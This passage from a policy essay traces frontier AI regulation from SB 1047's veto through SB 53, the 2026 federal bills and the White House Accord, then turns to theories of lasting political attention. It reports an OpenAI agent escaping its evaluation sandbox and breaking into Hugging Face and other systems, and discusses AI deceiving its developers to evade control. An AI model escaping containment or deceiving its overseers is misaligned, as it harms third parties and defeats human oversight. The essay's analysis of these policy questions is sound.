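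Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone really opposed the bill for not covering small models, and suspects that Newsom was repaying wealthy supporters. One of them, the investor Ron Conway, had given $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against the bill. But the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups did object to the omission of small models. In a 2025 letter about another bill, they repeated their position that small developers can make risky models, and cited DeepSeek. Still, model size does not seem to have been Newsom's main concern. The law he signed a year after vetoing the bill used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applied most of its duties to even fewer companies, but differed mainly in requiring much less of them.

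### The retreat in Washington and Paris

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending its requirement to report large training runs. Republicans had promised this in their July 2024 platform, where they described the order as an obstacle to innovation that imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

The Paris summit on 10 and 11 February showed how far other governments had moved. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit well before the American election, so Trump's victory does not fully explain the change. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described the meeting and admitted that he and many others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI. Delegates heard from the opening address on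 that existential risk was science fiction, while researchers and companies presented their safety work in nearby hotels. Vice President JD Vance said, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and attacked countries that wanted burdensome rules. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. Britain complained that it did not deal adequately with national security, while observers thought the Americans disliked its language on diversity and inclusion.

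Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. State attorneys general and Republican governors objected, along with child safety groups and musicians who wanted to keep state protections against voice cloning. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Senators were more divided than this margin suggests, because many had been willing to accept a shorter ban until a compromise collapsed the day before. The vote also did not show support for rules on catastrophic risk, since child safety groups and musicians had opposed the ban for other reasons. But it left California and New York free to pass such rules. In December Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge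 state AI laws in court, but the order could not repeal them.

### The institutes and the European duties

Britain and the United States kept the AI safety institutes they had announced in 2023 but removed the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit in February 2025. It dropped work on bias and freedom of speech but kept its research on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, but the centre continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In July the administration's AI plan made it responsible for evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

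In Europe, the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. That November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, but not these duties. The duties survived and Biden's order did not largely because Trump could revoke the order alone, whereas the Commission would have needed the approval of both Parliament and the member governments to repeal the duties.

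### SB 53 as a lesson from defeat

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and two other academic and policy leaders to head a working group on frontier models. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The comparison below draws on the final text of SB 1047 and the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*.

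| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage for some harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
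| Safety standard | Reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | The company publishes its own framework and must follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; the company discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
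| Models used inside the company | Same tests and safeguards as for release | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
| Cloud providers | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No requirement |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
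| Updating the threshold | State agency, with approval from a new board | State department advises; the legislature decides |
| CalCompute | Included | Included |

The largest concession was dropping SB 1047's safety standard, which would have let a court find a company's precautions inadequate. A company with weak precautions complies with SB 53 as long as it describes them honestly and follows them. Wiener kept the principle that a state may impose duties on developers because of catastrophic risk, but gave up the power to stop a dangerous release. SB 53 also added a requirement that developers report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

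Some of these changes look like learning. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, had advised future drafters to leave companies free but require a minimum of openness, an approach they called "trust but verify". The working group endorsed this approach, and Anthropic cited it when supporting SB 53, contrasting it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. Other changes are better explained by bargaining. Legislators removed the audits to satisfy opponents, although the working group had favoured independent evaluation. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although the group had warned against defining coverage by company size because small developers can build risky models.

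The concessions reduced the opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, now said it would drop its opposition if legislators amended the bill further. Supporters included the Future of Life Institute, labour unions and the Parents Television and Media Council.

New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and bring most of the text into line with California's law, while keeping the 72-hour deadline.

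### Leicht's case that advocates moved too early

Two months after the SB 1047 veto, Anton Leicht, a policy researcher in Germany, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that advocates had used their first policy window on premature regulation when they should have built institutions. The events of 2025 supported some of his premises better than others.

He first argued that the policy window opened in late 2022, before AI had most of the dangerous abilities that advocates feared, so any binding rule had to address future systems. SB 1047 did this. In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill.

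Leicht then argued that such rules are unpopular because their costs come immediately and their benefits come later. California's record partly supports him. By CSET's count, the state enacted 18 AI laws in 2024, on subjects such as deepfakes and patient communication, where voters could see who would benefit. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. But the poll result suggests that the bill was unpopular with organised interests rather than with the public.

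He also thought early warnings would make advocates lose credibility, as he believed warnings about biological weapons already had. AI soon came closer to what those warnings described. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make such weapons, and OpenAI took a similar step in July. In November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out much of a spying campaign. Officials in Paris had dismissed catastrophic risk in February, but they also had new governments to please and investments to announce, so it is hard to blame earlier warnings for their attitude.

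Leicht's premise about alliances held up less well. He feared that support from groups such as the actors' union would make safety look like a partisan cause. Biden's order did suffer from its association with one party. But an alliance at least as broad got SB 53 passed in California, and Republicans helped defeat the moratorium on state laws.

He expected opponents to return stronger and to ignore concessions. Several opponents in Sacramento softened instead, but nationally he was right. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict AI rules.

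Leicht was largely right about the institutes, which survived changes of government in both countries. But they could not require companies to provide information, while the European duties, whose reach he doubted, took effect on time. SB 53 is the strongest evidence against his conclusion. Newsom appointed the working group in response to the bill he had vetoed, so without that supposedly premature attempt, California would probably not have had a frontier AI law in 2025. Leicht could fairly reply that he had doubted the prospects of comprehensive legislation, and that SB 53 is not comprehensive because it includes no audits and no power to block a model.

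His argument also assumes that the danger will grow gradually and produce clear warnings, so that a better opportunity to act comes in time. He acknowledged that some serious scholars disagree and that his case is weaker if they are right. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London offered advice that depends less on this assumption. Whittlestone recommended pursuing measures that serve goals governments already have, such as preparing for cyberattacks, while drafting stricter rules for when an incident or a striking new capability revives their interest in AI safety.

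## Cyber-capable models and the return of binding proposals, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose skill at attacking computer systems alarmed officials who had shown little interest in AI safety. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous model, but none is law. Meanwhile, the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's reporting requirement on its first day, had obtained voluntary promises from six companies to hire outside auditors.

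### A danger that officials could test

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the shift in Washington after April remarkable and most noticeable among prominent Trump officials. They had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. That spring, the White House began discussing testing models before release.

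Part of the reason is probably that hacking by AI models fell within the work of existing government agencies. In 2016 no agency was responsible for the risk of losing control of an AI system, and nobody could say what to measure. By 2026 several agencies defended computer networks, and the administration's AI plan had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former safety institute, to evaluate models for national security risks. A tester can ask a model to break into a copy of a company's network and see whether it succeeds. Officials could worry about the result without having a theory of superintelligence.

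Like ChatGPT, Mythos was a demonstration rather than a disaster, but what it demonstrated was a harmful ability, attacking computers. It still met Birkland's definition of a focusing event only imperfectly, because the announcement had no victims.

### The June draft and its price

In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have established CAISI by statute within the Commerce Department, and it defined a new kind of outside assessor, the "independent verification organization" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which had a budget of $15 million, and let it pay technical experts above the ordinary federal scale (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*,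 2026).

In exchange, the draft would have preempted (overridden with federal law) California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a newer law in Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it.

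OpenAI published its own blueprint that month. It included a federal check on frontier releases, private assessors, and liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. Thirteen months earlier, Sam Altman had told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

### A break-in during a test

Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how, in July, an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it while OpenAI evaluated it. The agent ran on two of the company's models, one of them an advanced internal prototype. It broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation.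 Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of another technology firm, Modal.

This incident fit Birkland's definition better than AlphaGo, ChatGPT or Mythos had. It was sudden and rare, it harmed identifiable companies and suggested that worse harm was possible, and legislators and the public learned of it within the same few days.

The Hugging Face incident can hardly have prompted the bills that came next, though, because they came so soon that legislators must have been working on them before they knew what had happened. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing before deployment on the day OpenAI took responsibility. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).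 News also broke that day of a bipartisan bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Lieu's stated aim was to prevent "catastrophic harm" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

The incident had more effect on the text of the bills. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, pushed for new language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

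The FRONTIER Act kept the oversight provisions of the June draft and dropped most of the rest. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the sponsors went from a 269-page draft to a bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, shows that the July version kept the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model and sorted developers into tiers by their spending on AI development over three years. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. The bill's preemption of state law was also narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that liked the bill, it would have preempted new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how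 people deploy and use AI.

### The employees' letter and the Accord

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The letter later had more than 1,300 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, which presented the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop later models on their own.

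Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. A week of activity in Congress followed. On 13 September, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". Stan (2026) then reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, give Washington the power to block unsafe models and override state laws. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, presented this as an unusual moment of agreement between the parties. Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, made a similar appeal to House leaders.

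None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The White House acted first. On 29 September, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI of any kind. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term that way, the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead its work on AI, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

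The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Like the Accord, the July 2023 commitments were voluntary and included outside testing, but they set no deadline for hiring an auditor.

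### The midterms

Democrats expected to win the November elections and prepared for them. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) identified a federal role in testing as the main idea. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that some in the party feared Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress met.

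The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. AI was more prominent than in any earlier campaign, but candidates talked mostly about lost jobs, electricity bills they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did badly while groups favouring safety rules did well. Legislators who feared the industry's money in 2025 therefore have less reason to fear it now.

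The result made strong legislation more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it, or two thirds of both houses would have to override a veto. Bills that this Congress does not pass will lapse when it ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

### Three bills in two weeks

Beyer and two colleagues, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to the Targeted News Service. By then, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three bills for Transformer, which clearly favors Congress passing something like them.

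| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with CAISI setting requirements |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
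| Power to block | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |
| Limits on the pace of capability growth | None directly | None directly | CAISI could require developers to set bounds and keep to them |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

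MONITOR is a licensing scheme of the kind Altman requested in May 2023. Hashim and colleagues add that it would in effect write the administration's current approach into law, so the main change for a company would be that the government could compel what it now gets by agreement.

SAFE goes furthest, since its evaluators would test a model before a company used it internally and again before release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would presumably include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes civil penalties. The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed it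 in January 2027, that would be the middle of 2028. The delay is more than twice as long as the time between the announcement of Mythos and the publication of the draft.

All three bills leave stronger state laws alone, although the June draft, the July version of FRONTIER and the Senate draft of September would each have overridden some of them. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It may also have lost the bills some support. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally sponsoring the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy, the only Republican to put her name to any of the three bills, welcomed the freedom hers leaves to Utah.

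### From counting operations to testing models

The 2023 thresholds were based on training compute, which by late 2026 was no longer a reliable guide to a model's capabilities. Jared Kaplan's figures suggest that most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen outside the July FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model. The new bills focus mainly on what a model can do, though training compute can still determine which developers a law covers.

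Testing requires far more from a government than counting does. The government needs access to the model, often before the public knows it exists, along with tests that reveal dangerous abilities, a standard to compare the results with, and an official willing to stop a valuable product because of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines OpenAI's blueprint, warns that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. The institute counts about five frontier laboratories, so CAISI's $15 million comes to about $3 million per laboratory, and the $100 million in the June draft would have come to about $20 million. Even that larger amount is much less than a laboratory might spend on training one model.

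The bills differ on who should do the checking. Independent verification organisations would let the government draw on private experts, but someone would first have to create that industry, and auditors paid by developers have a reason to please them. The institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are so few laboratories. Evaluators who work inside a company, as SAFE proposes, would see more than visitors do, but they might come to share the company's outlook. This is a common worry about the examiners whom the American government stations inside large banks.

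The break-in at Hugging Face showed a limit of rules that apply only at release. OpenAI had not released the prototype involved, and the harm happened during the kind of test that a release rule would require. The incident is the best argument for SAFE's coverage of internal use and for the containment language Subramanyam wanted. It also suggests that evaluators will need their own secure facilities or the authority to inspect the developer's.

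### Whether policymakers understood more than hacking

Many people who worry about catastrophe complained that officials understood the danger of AI as a hacking tool but not the danger of losing control of it. The June draft, written to replace California's SB 53, supported that complaint. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the state laws in one way, because it did not require actual harm, but left out models that deceive their developers to escape control. The draft would therefore have dropped the SB 53 provision that dealt most directly with loss of control.

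The complaint was weaker by the autumn. The July incident involved both hacking and loss of control, since the intruder was an AI system that had escaped from its developer. Senator Schiff wrote in September of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called the technology "science fiction come to life." Officials had dismissed the fear by comparing it to science fiction in 2016 and again in Paris in 2025. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

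A kill switch works if the developer can still reach every copy of the model, which is least likely in the case that people fear most. SAFE goes further by letting CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect allow the government to forbid fully automated AI research. Neither FRONTIER nor MONITOR deals directly with AI that improves itself. Hacking is likely to keep most of the attention for now, since in early December the National Security Agency was urging immediate upgrades to cryptography after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

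### The charge of capture and the case for resilience

Anthropic's own proposals gave arguments to critics on opposite sides. In October it circulated a draft bill to legislators, and *Politico* published a leaked copy. A company spokesperson said the bill would make developers test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and keep strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop.

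In November Amodei published a much stronger outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

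Capture can mean that a company obtains weak rules for itself or strict rules that its rivals cannot afford to follow. The October draft looks more like the first kind, but Sacks's objection to the November outline makes sense only if he means the second. Compulsory evaluations do favour firms that already employ safety staff. However, a waiting period most restricts the company with the strongest model, and a company trying to protect its lead would hardly ask for officials to have the power to stop its training. Sacks also has to explain why more than a thousand employees of competing companies asked for something similar in July. Suspicion of capture is still reasonable for the details of any bill, such as which companies a spending threshold covers, because a company can influence those without attracting much notice.

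Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a different doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep growing fast, and they take seriously the idea that it may automate AI research. But they expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. On this view, a government that focuses on deciding which models can be released may neglect to protect hospitals and water companies from hackers who use older models.

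They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, test scores could make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. That applies less to hacking than to most abilities, because a break-in is easy to verify, and OpenAI's agent broke into real systems. Resilience and testing can also be combined, since a few weeks' delay before a release is more useful if defenders spend it fixing the weaknesses the model can exploit.

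### Which theory explains the return

Binding proposals returned months before the election, so its result cannot have brought them back. The June draft, the July bills and the Accord all came while Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. Politicians do respond to elections they expect, as Cantwell's principles show. But voters complained mainly about jobs, household bills and children, which gives little support to the version of Kingdon's framework in which a problem window opens because politicians fear losing their seats. The election matters more for the terms of the proposals, because expected and then actual Democratic majorities probably made it easier to drop preemption.

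Many of the policy ideas were available long before 2026. Altman's request for licensing and Jeff Alstott's proposal for independent assessors both date from 2023, and SB 1047 included outside audits. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal evaluations. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that their bill gave the Energy Department 360 days to recommend permanent oversight of advanced AI, with licensing and a new agency among the options. Obernolte and Trahan could write a bill in seven weeks because these ideas already existed, but most of them had also been available throughout the retreat of 2025, so their availability does not explain why the bill was written in 2026.

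The demonstrated capability best explains the timing. The president had not changed, and his officials had the same commercial reasons to resist regulation as in 2025, but their position shifted after Mythos. The multiple streams framework fits this sequence well, since a new problem opened the policy window and proposals were already available. Baumgartner and Jones's theory partly fits too, because AI came to be seen as a weapon that might escape its owner, and a director of national intelligence took charge of the policy. But their theory also predicts a burst of legal change, and so far there have been only bills and promises.

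SAFE's limits on the pace of capability growth do not fit Kingdon's account well. The 2023 pause letter had asked for a halt, but nobody had worked out how to set and enforce a limit on pace. The employees who wrote in July 2026 asked the government to help develop the tools for one. Four months later, the bill's sponsors proposed to let CAISI impose such limits and left the agency to work out how to measure them.

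## What predicts whether political attention lasts

President Trump revoked the American requirement to report large training runs less than fifteen months after President Biden created it. The European requirements took effect on schedule, and the British and American safety institutes continued under new names. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic had lost interest in catastrophic AI risk by early 2025, so that alone cannot explain why only some of these measures survived. It helps to consider how long interest in a problem lasts separately from what remains of the government's response afterwards.

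### After the peak

Downs expected interest to fade once people understood the costs. Peters and Hogwood tested this by comparing public opinion with changes to federal organisations. They used 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. For each of twelve policy areas, they found the decade in which people mentioned it most. In seven areas, the government was also busiest creating, replacing and abolishing organisations in that decade. In four, including the environment, it was busiest in the next decade. In social welfare, government activity peaked before public interest. Decades are too coarse a measure to establish causation, but governments often seem to keep creating and changing organisations after public interest has declined.

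Peters and Hogwood distinguished between a government keeping an existing organisation as it is, abolishing it, and replacing it with another that does similar work. Replacement became common after a burst of creation. In commerce, it accounted for 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. The debate over replacing an organisation also differs from the debate over creating it, because people already accept the issue as government business.

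They found that activity was 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it, but this finding is weaker than it looks. It covers only five policy areas, and by their own figures, one of them, education, was busiest in the last decade they studied. Housing, which is not among the five, peaked in the 1940s and then had about 16 changes a decade, the same as in the 1930s. The count also includes abolitions, so a government dismantling its programmes would appear active.

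Polls on the environment, Downs's own example, support the milder conclusion that people can stop naming a problem as one of the biggest and still want the government to deal with it. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reports that pollution largely disappeared from Americans' lists of the biggest problems, while support for protecting the environment held up.

### Competition for limited space

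Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk explained the decline differently in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), treating public attention as a scarce resource. A newspaper has limited pages and a legislature has limited hearing days, so each has a "carrying capacity" for problems. An issue can therefore lose its place to another even if it is as serious as ever and nobody is bored with it. Attention to an issue grows for a while because a news story can prompt a hearing that produces more stories, but the issue needs a steady supply of drama to stay prominent.

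In this model, a few problems reach "celebrity status", according to a summary quoted in Hudson's *Celebrity status*. A larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. Catastrophic AI risk had celebrity status in 2023 and again in 2026. In between, researchers and campaigners kept some attention on it.

The model has a weakness like the one critics find in Kingdon's. Nobody can measure carrying capacity precisely, so an analyst can attribute almost any decline in attention to competition. But the model does imply that a problem holds attention longer if it regularly produces news. AI does this more than most predicted disasters, because companies release new systems every few months and each release gives reporters and officials a reason to return to the subject.

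### Institutions and the people who defend them

Baumgartner and Jones were more interested in what attention leaves behind. In the proposal for their 1993 book, they distinguished a "wave of enthusiasm" from a "wave of criticism", using nuclear power, tobacco and pesticides as examples. Enthusiasm tends to produce institutions that promote the subject and keep running it after the public stops paying attention. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and for more than two decades a small group of officials, legislators and companies controlled civilian nuclear power. Criticism then brought in opponents and new venues, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate body.

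Baumgartner and Jones later followed policy areas over about fifty years, but their theory does not predict which institution will last. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, quote their admission that it "will not help us to make point-specific predictions for particular policy issues".

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared how reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing fared after they passed. He concluded that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests and create new ones. Airline deregulation did both. After 1978 Congress phased out the board that had set fares and routes. New airlines entered the market and some old ones went bankrupt. As a result of these changes, few people remained who could restore the old system.

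Government purchasing changed less. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) summarises Patashnik's verdict on a purchasing reform that Kelman led in the Clinton administration. The reform won over career staff, attracted new technology suppliers and abolished a forum where losing bidders could protest. But the old interest groups remained, and legislators could still gain more from a scandal than from encouraging officials to take risks.

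A reform can also create opponents. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover very large medical bills. It charged older people for the new benefits, but many of those who paid the most already had such cover. Congress repealed the law 16 months after passing it, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government notes in its account of Patashnik's cases.

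Party control matters too, but it doesn't always predict what lasts. Patashnik and Zelizer cite statistical evidence that American laws stay in their original form longer if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when they passed. As an exception, they describe the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many loopholes. George H. W. Bush, the sitting vice president, won the presidency in 1988 and then pushed for new corporate ones.

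Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that policy analysts check whether a proposal can pass but seldom ask whether it will build support afterwards. Kingdon's five tests have the same limitation. A reporting duty that costs little and offends few people does well on them but may have no defenders when the government changes.

*Persistent Unilateral Action* notes that scholars usually consider measures a president takes alone easier to reverse than laws. In its formal model, whether such measures last depends on the power of interest groups. A weak group may need a sympathetic president to act first, because the policy can then strengthen the group and reduce its opponents' resistance. This takes time, and someone has to benefit from the policy. In practice, presidents have left most executive orders in place, particularly those that had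 already moved money, staff or property.

### Six candidate predictors

These studies suggest six features that might help a measure, or attention to the danger behind it, to last:

- a recurring indicator, meaning a number or type of event that regularly produces news about the danger;
- an agency with a budget, whose staff work on the danger whether or not it is in the news;
- a statute instead of an order, so that opponents need a legislative majority to remove it;
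- an organised constituency that would lose something if the measure ended;
- low partisanship, so that a new government has no promise to keep by abolishing it;
- costs that do not fall on one powerful industry, which would have both the motive and the money to fight.

The features overlap. A statute often creates the agency, and an industry that bears the costs can turn a technical question into a partisan one.

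### Asteroids and grey goo

Two older fears of catastrophe, one natural and one technological, had very different histories. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed about 700,000 kilometres from Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress asked NASA to study how to find such objects. Congress's interest grew in July 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and a 2005 statute set a goal of finding 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020.

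NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin, but the programme grew. Its budget rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. The increase began before February 2013, when an object about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured about 1,500 people. NASA opened a planetary defence office in 2016, and in 2022 it changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

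Martin Rees, a British astronomer, argues in the preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) that politicians have little incentive to address long-term global threats without "a clamour from voters". The asteroid programme is a counterexample, because voters never demanded it. But it cost little and restricted nobody, so Rees may still be right about dangers that are expensive to prevent.

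Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might consume the living world, a scenario he called "gray goo". Bill Joy brought the fear to a much larger audience in his 2000 essay, in which he also called for a halt to AGI research. In its 2003 nanotechnology research act, Congress asked for a study that would cover self-replicating machines.

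Then interest faded. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that such machines were possible in the foreseeable future, and focused on whether particles already in use were toxic. Drexler co-wrote a paper the same year arguing that manufacturers would not need machines capable of replicating out of control. Later rules dealt with the particles, such as a European Union requirement that cosmetics companies list nanomaterials on their labels.

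| Predictor | Near-Earth asteroids | Grey goo |
|---|---|---|
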